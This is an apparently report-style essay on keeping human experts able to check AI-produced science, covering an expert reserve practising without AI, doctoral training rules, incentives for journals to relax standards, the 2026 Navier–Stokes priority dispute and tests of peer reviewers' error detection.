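No well-known proposal exists for an expert reserve in science, meaning a group of people who stay in practice without AI, although a less prominent one may exist. In medicine, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* comes fairly close. It cites the FAA's guidance and argues that orthopaedic training should maintain surgeons' ability to work without AI and assess it periodically. Leonel da Silva and colleagues recommend better checklists, reviewers and grant conditions for AI-driven science, but not a reserve. Anyone designing one therefore has to borrow from other fields.

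A specialty needs a reserve of experts who stay in practice without AI if people act on results that no program can confirm, the skill takes years to rebuild, and people no longer practise it in their ordinary work. Identifying new crystals, judging conflicting evidence about a protein and analysing clinical trials are plausible candidates. In mathematics, preserving the ability to judge definitions and formal statements makes more sense than preserving the ability to check routine steps, which a proof assistant does better. A field where most people still work without AI doesn't need a reserve yet.

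Members should practise on real claims, following each one from the raw data to a conclusion with ordinary instruments and software but no AI. Since recent practice matters so much for pilots, a day or two every month or two is probably better than one long block a year. Members could use AI for the rest of their work, as pilots use the autopilot.

The field's main public funder should pay for the reserve by buying members' time from their employers. Otherwise members would fall behind colleagues who use AI every day, and few would volunteer. Companies that publish AI-generated results could contribute, but they shouldn't choose the members or the cases.

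Members would take a test when they join and every year after that, using cases whose answers are known from independent evidence. The first test would provide the baseline that Casner and colleagues lacked. Some cases should contain unfamiliar errors, and members shouldn't know in advance which cases contain errors.

A small panel from the field's professional society would decide when to call on the reserve. Good reasons include a disagreement between automated checkers over a result that someone is about to use, evidence that a popular model makes a systematic error, and the sudden withdrawal of a model the field depends on. Between emergencies, reserve members could work out the correct answers that institutions need to test automated checkers.

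### An example with 30 chemists

Suppose a chemistry society wants to be ready for a dispute like the one over the A-Lab's materials. It wants to be able to check 60 claimed compounds within four weeks, with two experts examining each one independently. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work in an emergency | 60 compounds × 2 experts × 2 days | 240 days |
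| Members needed | Each can spare 10 days | 24 |
| Members to recruit | A fifth are unavailable or have a conflict of interest | 30 |
| Time per member each year | 12 days of practice, 4 of tests, 4 of feedback and teaching | 20 days |
| Annual cost | 600 days at $1,000, plus $200,000 for staff and test cases | $800,000 |
| Extra cost of each emergency | 240 days at $1,000 | $240,000 |

Much of the practice would also be useful work. In 12 days, each member could examine six compounds, one a test case with a known answer and the other five real claims. With two experts checking each real claim, the 30 members could cover 75 compounds a year. If an expert using AI could do each check in half a day, working without it would take the group an extra 225 days, at a cost of $225,000. The rest of the money spent on these checks would pay for work that somebody had to do anyway.

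The separate annual test could consist of 20 shorter cases, each taking about an hour and a half. A member who gets 80% of such cases right in the long run would usually score between 60% and 95% on the test. The test could identify very weak members, but a ten-point fall in one person's score could easily be due to chance. If the cases varied enough, the average across all 30 members would be accurate to within about three points, so the society could see whether the group was losing its skills.

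Twelve days of practice is a guess, and the FAA's warning about quotas applies to it. The society could randomly assign half the members to six days and the other half to 18, which would cost the same as giving everyone 12. With 300 test answers a year from each half, it could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more, which is large. Several fields running the same experiment could together detect a smaller one.

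If members served for ten years, the society would also have to recruit three people each year. These recruits would need to have learned the skill already, which depends on how universities train researchers.

### How well the comparison with pilots holds up

Scientists usually have weeks to take over from an automated system, whereas pilots may have only seconds. A chemist who is out of practice might relearn enough in that time, so paying for constant practice makes sense only if relearning the skill would take longer than the decision can wait. For some specialties, it would be enough to make sure that at least one institution keeps teaching the subject, which happened by accident with celestial navigation.

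Pilots also know roughly what they will have to do, while research methods change. A reserve that practised the same techniques for ten years might be skilled only at checking kinds of claims that researchers no longer make. The society should therefore draw practice cases from recent papers and close the reserve for a technique once the field has abandoned that technique.

Scientists get slower feedback than pilots. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude hears an alarm, but a wrong label can stay in a protein database for 20 years. Without regular test cases, a reserve of experts who practice without AI could repeat the same mistake and become more confident in it.

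The most serious objection to keeping experts in practice is that AI may become better than any human at the task. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Practice doesn't solve this if the expert's best judgment is still worse than the machine's.

But a weaker checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose AI catches 950 of 1,000 wrong identifications and the experts catch 700. If the experts catch 20 of the 50 that AI missed, using both leaves 30 errors instead of 50. If they catch none of those 50, they add nothing. The experts' overall score is 70% in both cases, so the society has to test them on errors that AI has missed.

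The reserve would have only 600 days a year, so it would still have to limit its checks to important or disputed claims and small random samples. Its members would also reject some correct results, and someone would have to settle those disagreements with a new experiment.

The society should decide in advance when to end the experts' emergency role. For example, it could do so if they caught fewer than one in 50 of the AI's known misses for three years in a row. It might still pay a few people to understand the subject well enough to teach it or challenge a result, but it would need to justify that spending separately.

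## Training researchers to work and check without AI

To maintain a supply of practised experts, a field must keep training new ones. Researchers develop much of their judgment during a doctorate, often by making mistakes that a supervisor helps them find. AI can now do much of the work in which students used to make those mistakes. Doctoral programmes therefore have to decide which skills students must show without AI, when they may use it, and how to examine them.

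### Choosing the skills

A sensible starting point is to ask what someone would need to know to catch a mistake by an AI. A chemist who can't think of a second structure that would fit an X-ray pattern could not have questioned the A-Lab's compounds. A chemist who has forgotten the commands of a plotting program has lost very little. Each department would have to draw up its own list, but it might begin like this:

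| Field | Students must show without AI | Students may leave to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials chemistry | Identify a compound from its X-ray pattern and name the rival structures | Converting files and drawing figures |
| Clinical research | Choose the outcome and analysis for a trial, and explain what could bias them | Writing code for the chosen analysis |
| Mathematics | Judge whether a Lean statement matches the theorem | Searching Mathlib and filling in routine steps |

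### Current rules and proposals

A committee of MIT faculty, students and staff published a report in August 2026 on AI in teaching, learning and research training (MIT, 2026). It recommends that instructors decide what students should be able to do before deciding whether to allow AI. It opposes a single rule for the whole university, since a first-year student still learning the basics needs different rules from a doctoral student who uses AI to speed up a literature review in a familiar field. Each course would instead choose whether AI is unrestricted, allowed only as support, required or banned. The committee concedes that a ban is hard to enforce, because nobody can police what students do outside class.

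The committee suggests oral exams, portfolios, and take-home work followed by a conversation in class. It warns against relying too heavily on short timed exams, because that would give students less reason to struggle with long, difficult problems. It also wants all students to state in their theses how they used AI. These statements are worth having, but the low disclosure rates at journals suggest that examiners won't learn much from them. The committee leaves departments to decide what a doctoral student must do without AI.

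These recommendations are not binding. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) relayed the ones about courses to teaching staff, including that every class should post an AI policy and the reasons for it.

In Britain, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose changing the viva, the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The student would submit a map of the thesis's main claims, showing which ones came from AI, what each depends on and who checked it. Examiners could then ask why the student accepted a claim, and how the conclusion would change if that claim were wrong. A student who had merely assembled AI output would find the second question hard to answer. The proposal is untested, and a tidy map could make a weak argument look better than it is.

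Two existing rules outside universities require people to work without AI. UKRI bans AI in interviews, so some researchers have to explain their projects unaided to win a grant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes how competitive programming separates practice from examination. Programmers can practise on Codeforces, a website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, but they can't use AI at the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

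### How practising with AI affects learning

The best-known experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. It covered about 50 classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three groups among nearly 1,000 students. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, one with an AI tutor that gave hints without giving away the answer, and one without AI. All then took a test without AI.

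| Practised with | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Unaided test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot scored about a sixth lower on the test than those who practised alone. The guarded tutor avoided this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who used it did no better than those who practised alone. Their practice grades had more than doubled, so a supervisor who judges students by their AI-assisted work could badly overestimate how much they have learned. The students may make the same mistake, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning.

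The students in this trial were teenagers who studied school topics for a few hours using a model that is now old. A guarded tutor would also protect doctoral students less, because they choose their own tools and can switch to an ordinary chatbot whenever the tutor does not give them an answer.

An experiment with programmers comes closer to research training. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

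In Shen and Tamkin's study at Anthropic, programmers who used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and those who worked without it averaged about 65%, according to a chart from the company. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives it as 17%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random programmer from the unaided group would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 unaided programmers ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

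The widest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill closest to checking someone else's result. The unaided programmers ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. But the registered plan did not include this breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

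| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
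| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The top three rows are weak evidence for how students should use AI, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use it. The better learners may simply have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In this experiment, people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help. It tested them without AI before and after, and found less improvement where the help had replaced their own reasoning.

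None of these experiments tested research students, or checked months later whether the difference had lasted. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effects did not differ significantly between disciplines, lengths of study or versions of the model. That gives some reason to expect results to carry over between settings, but a real difference can also fail to reach significance when there are too few studies.

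Universities could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning new doctoral students to a first year with or without AI, then testing everyone unaided a year later. They would need about 126 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, which is somewhat smaller than the gap among the programmers. Few departments admit that many students at once, so several would have to cooperate.

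### Three ways to organise a doctorate

One option is to ban AI until students pass an examination in the core skills. The experiments support this approach, because people who struggled with new material alone generally learned more than those who handed the work to AI. However, students may publish less in their first year and have less time to learn to use AI well. In a 2025 survey by MIT's student newspaper, only 25% of respondents thought the university was preparing them adequately to use AI, though more than two-thirds expected it to matter in their careers. A ban should therefore cover only the listed skills and end on a fixed date.

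A programme could instead allow AI throughout and rely on unaided examinations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* offers some evidence from the records of 10,419 Codeforces users between 2018 and 2025. A style of practice associated with AI went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. Among those who reached the collegiate contest in the AI era, a stronger shift towards that style went with better results without AI. One explanation is that qualifying for the contest selects people who use AI to practise more rather than to replace their practice. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that the strongest programmers would have improved anyway.

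If that explanation is right, unaided examinations can identify who has learned, but they don't teach the others. A contest can turn away thousands of people, but a doctoral student whose problem is first discovered at the viva has wasted several years, so programmes need to start the examinations early. Having two examiners question each of 40 students for 90 minutes a year would take 120 hours of staff time.

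Someone also has to supervise the examination. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. After a more explicit warning, about 25% still did. This stopped only after the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and watched recordings of people's screens. A take-home examination "without AI" is therefore a very poor test of what students can do on their own. MIT's committee prefers supervised examinations in person to software that locks down a student's computer.

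A programme can also teach error-finding directly, for instance by having students reproduce published results as coursework. If 20 students each reproduced two papers a year, the field would get 40 more checks, and marking the reports would take 200 hours of staff time at five hours each. Rerunning code that already works teaches very little, and an AI agent can do it in minutes. Students would learn more by starting from the raw data, writing the analysis themselves and explaining any difference from the published numbers. Some of the papers should contain errors that the teacher knows about. Published corrections are a good source of these, but students can look them up, so mistakes from the department's own unpublished work may be better.

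The programmers' results support this approach only indirectly, because nobody explicitly taught them to find errors. The approach also depends on the other two, since a student who gives the whole exercise to an AI gets no practice. The best arrangement is probably a first year in which students learn the core skills without AI, partly by reproducing papers, followed by research with AI and a short oral examination every year.

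### The comparison with calculators

Critics of such rules can point out that people have worried about new tools before. Calculators and statistical software made it unnecessary to do long division and regressions by hand, yet science did not obviously suffer. On this view, a year without AI would teach students skills they will never need.

The argument is convincing when people can check the tool's answer without the skill it replaced. Someone who can't work out a square root by hand can still check that the square root of 2,000 is about 44.7, because 44.7 × 44.7 is about 1,998. Researchers can check much of what AI does for them in a similar way. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search.

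That argument is much less convincing when the tool also makes the choices. Statistical software calculated the regression, but researchers still had to decide which regression made sense, and could learn from choosing badly. An AI agent can make that decision for them. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between earlier instruments, which extended perception or sped up calculation, and AI, which is beginning to propose, criticise and revise models. They favour developing such systems, but worry that scientists who hand over the difficult work will lose their patience with uncertainty and their ability to form original ideas.

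*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the reassuring history depends on people having kept learning in the usual way even as new technologies changed their jobs. AI may interfere with the learning itself. The usual statistics could easily miss this, because they mostly record how people use skills they already have. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the short experiments don't show that it is.

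Some skills that look like judgment today may also become largely unnecessary, as long division has. Proof assistants have already made it less important for mathematicians to check routine steps. Departments should review their lists every few years and drop any skill for which a reliable independent check has appeared.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

Training researchers only helps if laboratories hire them. Some instructors told MIT's committee that they were considering using AI agents as research assistants instead of undergraduates. MIT's undergraduate research programme reaches 93% of its undergraduates, and the committee regards it as an apprenticeship whose apparent inefficiency is part of its purpose. But a laboratory that switches to AI saves money immediately, and the loss of a future expert is spread across the whole field.

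The loss also takes a long time to appear. Suppose a field has 300 senior checkers who each serve for 30 years, and ten retire every year. Training one takes ten years, and one in five new doctoral students eventually becomes one, so the field needs 50 new students a year. If AI leads laboratories to take only 25, the number of senior checkers stays at 300 for the first ten years. It then falls by five a year, because only five people replace the ten who retire.

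| Years after the cut | Senior checkers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 300 |
| 20 | 250 |
| 30 | 200 |
| 40 | 150 |

If the field noticed the decline in year 15 and immediately went back to admitting 50 students, the number of checkers would still fall to 225 by year 25, because the new students would need ten years to train. It would then stay at 225 for another 15 years, because new checkers would only replace those who retired. The same decline would occur if the field kept admitting 50 students but only one in ten learned enough to become a checker.

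Those who do get junior posts may learn less from their seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study based on interviews with junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts described no longer asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. The developers still asked them about project conventions, business rules and overall design. Fewer basic questions save seniors time, but supervisors also discover through such questions that a student has misunderstood something. Most of the developers thought that learning through AI was shallower. They are a small group from another occupation, so the findings are only suggestive for science.

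AI could reduce the shortage as well as cause it. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI could find gaps in a student's knowledge and set exercises, which might let one supervisor train more people. A field may also need fewer senior checkers if automatic checks improve. But a field that cuts its intake now is betting on those improvements ten years or more in advance, and can't quickly reverse the decision if they don't happen.

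Funders can pay for training separately from research output, so that a laboratory doesn't lose money by choosing a student over an AI agent. For example, a grant that pays for AI agents could also fund a student to check a sample of the agents' results under supervision. Citing recent economic work, Jimenez and colleagues warn that AI may also weaken people's incentive to acquire expertise. Universities would therefore have to give weight to the ability to check results without AI when they hire, or students would have little reason to spend a year learning to do it.

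## Holding standards when rivals relax theirs

A university that makes its doctoral students work without AI for a year may publish less than its rivals that year and lose grants to them. Journals and laboratories have the same problem. Authors can choose a journal that has looser checks, the laboratory that announces first gets most of the credit, and governments want results quickly. An institution that keeps checking when its rivals don't can therefore lose out to them, even if it is right about the value of checking.

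### A game with two journals

Suppose two journals compete for the same authors, and each must choose between strict and relaxed checks. The numbers below show how well each journal does, counting both income and reputation.

| | Journal B is strict | Journal B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Journal A is strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Journal A relaxes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

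If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict too and 4 by relaxing, because relaxing attracts some of B's authors. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by relaxing. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing, and the same is true of B. So both relax and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

If an association fines any journal that relaxes 2 points, a journal that relaxes alone gets 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 3 for staying strict. If the other journal also relaxes, it gets 0, compared with 1 for staying strict. Both journals then do better by staying strict. Any fine above 1 point would have this effect if the association caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to be above 2. A joint promise without a penalty would leave the payoffs unchanged, so each journal would still do better by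 relaxing.

Journals can sometimes maintain standards without an association, because they compete year after year and one can retaliate when another relaxes. If journal A relaxes its standards, it gains one point a year until journal B notices and relaxes too, then loses one point a year after that. Over ten years, A loses eight points overall if B notices after one year but gains two if B notices after six. Retaliation therefore works badly for standards that outsiders can't see, such as how carefully an editor reads.

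### Races, deadlines and mass retractions

The best test of the model comes from structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, where every structure has objective quality scores. The structures that looked most promising in advance attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race itself lowered the quality.

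Deadlines can have a similar effect even without a rival. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to decide on most new drugs by a fixed date. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that, compared with drugs approved at other times, those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the FDA's strongest warning (1.2 to 20.5).

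These intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. But Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 follow-up. Even if difficult drugs take longer to review, that is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which took longer still.

Hindawi, an open-access journal publisher, shows what can happen when relaxed standards come to light. It charged authors for each paper it accepted, and guest editors ran many of its special issues. Paper mills exploited the special issues to publish fake work. Wiley bought Hindawi in 2021 for $298 million and had to retract more than 8,000 of its articles in 2023 alone. In March of that year, Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from its Web of Science index. Many universities count only indexed papers, so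 authors had much less reason to submit to those journals. Wiley later retired the Hindawi name.

In the game's terms, Hindawi got 4 for several years and then much less than 2. Nobody has shown that it relaxed its standards because of its rivals, since a fee for every accepted paper rewards volume even without competition. The case suggests that a penalty works best if it comes from an organisation that authors can't avoid, but this one came after thousands of bad papers had entered the literature.

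### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two groups raced to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a blowup, in which part of a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In one group, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who was collaborating in a personal capacity, used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The other group, OpenAI, used an unreleased model. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that OpenAI's model used, in which an outside force pushes the fluid.

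On 7 September Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI announced one for the full Navier–Stokes equations 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

Some of the story is undisputed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model then wrote and checked it in Lean in 17 hours. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing for all the problems the company tried that week would have cost $15 million to $20 million according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), or $22.5 million according to Mint.

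The two sides disagree about what else OpenAI knew. Buckmaster believes that someone, or perhaps the agents, had learned of his and Alpöge's approach, though he told NPR his evidence was circumstantial. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has since said an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders would probably need access to OpenAI's training records to confirm this.

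They also disagree about what OpenAI offered. Buckmaster says the company twice asked him to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times, *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*) and denies asking for Alpöge's name to be removed (Washenko, 2026, *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*). OpenAI says it offered to announce the results together and recognise the pair's priority. The discussions were private, so we can't tell from the public record who is right.

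The competition model does not depend on the answer. OpenAI says a rumour that rivals had succeeded was enough to start a multimillion-dollar effort within days. Even a rumour that reveals nothing about the method is useful, because it suggests that existing tools can solve the problem.

During the race, both groups had their results checked in Lean, but neither took the time to write a readable paper. Buckmaster held back a further result because its Lean check had not finished, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes. Mathematicians told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page paper was virtually unreadable. Buckmaster apologised for his own Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said OpenAI's haste had forced him to publish before he was ready. Computational Complexity describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before explaining it. The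 formal check took OpenAI less than a day and helped establish its claim, while a good explanation takes weeks and does not help the author win the race.

The pressure may have continued. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. They posted it without a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step. According to Hindustan Times, they write in the paper that the file will follow.

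The dispute has also damaged trust. Buckmaster now avoids entering ideas he considers original into AI tools, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He also fears that grant reviewers who summarise proposals with a chatbot could expose unpublished ideas to AI companies. He offers no evidence that any company has used ideas from proposals. But if other researchers share his fear, they will show less of their work before publication, and colleagues will have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

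### National programmes

Governments are also racing. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI. His executive order described the United States as in a race for global technology dominance and compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy had to combine federal data, supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform, and demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

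The order requires the department to track where data and models came from, vet the platform's users and report on results every year. It does not require independent replication or reserve any money for checking, although individual grants could do both. Under another executive order, from May 2025, the science that all federal agencies fund should be reproducible, transparent and subject to unbiased peer review. This standard is fairly demanding, but it also comes without money for the people who would have to do the checking. Critics worry that political appointees could use it to reject findings they dislike.

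The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025, with a pilot called RAISE that pools computing power, data and researchers. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI, researchers are responsible for whatever they produce with it. China's State Council put science first among the fields covered by its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025.

The way a government measures productivity will affect how much anyone checks results. Suppose one programme announces 1,000 results and 60% are right, while another announces 700 and 95% are right. The first looks more productive if the government counts announced results, but the second has more correct ones (665 compared with 600). A government has a stronger reason than a journal to prefer the second programme, because the government may spend public money on wrong results. It could reserve a small share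 of each programme's budget for independent checks and report only confirmed results as successes.

### How medical editors made trial registration normal

Before 2005, drug companies could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones. A public register of trials makes this easier to detect. The United States had one, but many companies ignored a 1997 law requiring them to register trials for serious diseases. A single journal that insisted on registration would have lost important trials to its rivals.

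In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, then made up of editors from about a dozen leading journals, announced that its members would all refuse to publish unregistered trials. The rule covered trials that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005 and gave older ones until 13 September 2005 to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, in less than five months.

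The rule worked because all the journals applied it from the same date and with the same sanction. None of them lost authors by going first, and companies couldn't escape the sanction by submitting to another member journal. Agreement was easy because there were few journals, and companies needed them because doctors read them. Registration was also free and fairly quick, and an editor could confirm it by looking up a number.

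Controlling what companies wrote in the register was harder. They left the main outcome field blank for 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) later examined 323 trials published in leading journals. Fewer than half had been registered with a clear main outcome before the trial ended, and in 31% of those the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. A shared rule can quickly get authors to take a simple step, but someone still has to check that they did it properly.

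### Whether a shared rule would work for AI-produced science

AI-produced science meets only some of the conditions that helped the medical editors.

| Condition | Trial registration in 2005 | AI-produced science |
|---|---|---|
| Few gatekeepers | About a dozen leading journals | arXiv and a few conferences in computing; many more journals in most other fields |
| A sanction that matters | Drug companies needed these journals | Academics need publications, but AI companies can post results on their own sites |
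| A common date | 1 July 2005 for new trials | Easy to set |
| Cheap to follow | A free online form | Data and code are often cheap to supply; a readable explanation is not |
| Easy to confirm | Look up the registration number | Easy for a Lean proof or working code; hard for undisclosed AI use |

A narrow rule that covers academics, such as requiring data and working code, therefore has the best prospects. The main machine-learning conferences could agree to adopt one starting in the same year. In a field with hundreds of journals, the ten that matter most for promotion could adopt it first, and index providers could later require it of the journals they list.

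Ma's more ambitious proposal is a "blueprint" that sets out a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions and how they depend on one another. The author would do this work once, and every later reader would save time. But a journal that was alone in requiring blueprints would probably lose authors, so journals would also need to introduce this requirement on the same date. Blueprints would need trials first, since Ma has built only a prototype.

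A rule for journals would hardly affect AI companies. The Clay Mathematics Institute said its review of the Navier–Stokes proof would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times. The institute can insist on its two-year wait because nobody else awards its prize. But OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so it loses nothing by ignoring the institute's standards.

Mathematicians have mostly relied on advice instead. Within two days, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools. The advisory group AGMAI formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about creating a board. Its members chose to be independent and unpaid. The group offers recommendations to any AI company but says it has no power over any company's decisions. It based its recommendations on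 more than 600 replies from mathematicians, and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to NPR, OpenAI had already said the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new results.

Advice without a sanction is like the joint promise in the two-journal game, and it seems to have had limited success. At a Royal Society meeting in late October, mathematicians complained that the companies weren't keeping their promises to be more open (Hindustan Times). Public criticism has some effect. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there objected (Mint), though giving up a sponsorship hurts a company much less than losing a race to a rival.

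Another approach is to reduce the disadvantage of coming second. Since 2018, the journal PLOS Biology has been willing to consider a paper for six months after a competing one appears. Fields could also let researchers establish priority before they publish. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed, dated letters for this purpose since the eighteenth century. A mathematician today could deposit a Lean proof with an academy to establish the date, then spend a few months writing a readable paper. The deposit should open automatically after perhaps six months, so that people can't claim a result while keeping it from everyone else. This would have reduced the pressure on Buckmaster and Alpöge to rush, though it wouldn't stop a company from rushing to announce first for the publicity.

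### When a lower standard is better

Strict checking can do harm by delaying useful results. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster drug reviews under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 years. This is compatible with Carpenter and colleagues' findings, because faster review can help patients overall even if the rush just before a deadline hurts some of them. The FDA became faster partly because the companies' fees paid for more reviewers.

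Waiting for a particular check sometimes has very little benefit. In June 2020, the British RECOVERY trial reported that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. British hospitals could use it for these patients that day, a month before a journal published the peer-reviewed results. The trial was large, randomized and registered, so peer review was unlikely to reverse its main finding, and waiting would have led to more deaths.

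The earlier rule for replication, that a check is worth paying for if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, leaves out this cost of waiting. If *D* is the benefit people lose by waiting for a result that turns out to be right, the check is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose a wrong result would cost $4 million, a right one brings in $1 million a month, and a check costs $200,000 and always gives the right answer. If the check takes three months, it is worth doing only if the chance that the result is wrong exceeds 46%. If it takes a week, the threshold falls to about 11%. A faster check is therefore worth using on many more results, so an institution under pressure to relax its standards should first try to speed up its checks.

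Strict rules can also protect incumbents. A requirement that costs $20,000 per paper is trivial for a large company but could exclude a small laboratory. The leading journals in a field could use a shared rule to keep out newcomers or unfamiliar methods. Trial registration largely avoided this because the register was free and open to anyone, and the editors exempted early trials that tested only toxicity or how the body processes a drug.

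In the two-journal game, both journals do better when both are strict. That may not be true when being strict means having a second referee reread routine steps that Lean has already confirmed. If both journals would get 3.5 by dropping that referee, a binding rule that requires one would hold them at 3. Any shared rule should therefore expire after a few years unless the journals bound by it can show that the check still catches errors that matter.

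## Testing whether people can still find errors

A journal can find out whether its checks still work by planting errors in papers and counting how many its reviewers find. Random audits need the same test, because an audit reveals little if the auditors don't notice mistakes. Medical editors ran these tests long before anyone reviewed papers with AI, and their reviewers missed many of the errors.

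### What reviewers found before AI

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

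Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps peer reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a day of in-person training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Before the training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors. On the next paper, the two trained groups averaged 3.14 and 2.96, and the untrained group averaged 2.13. Six months later, the advantage had disappeared. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

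The low scores don't seem to result from using artificial errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Journals usually assign several reviewers to each paper, and together they find more errors than one would alone. If three reviewers each independently find a quarter of the errors, together they find 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, but fewer if they all notice the same obvious mistakes. Reviewers missed most errors even in 1998, so a low score today isn't evidence that AI has weakened their skills. To detect a decline, an institution needs its own earlier scores.

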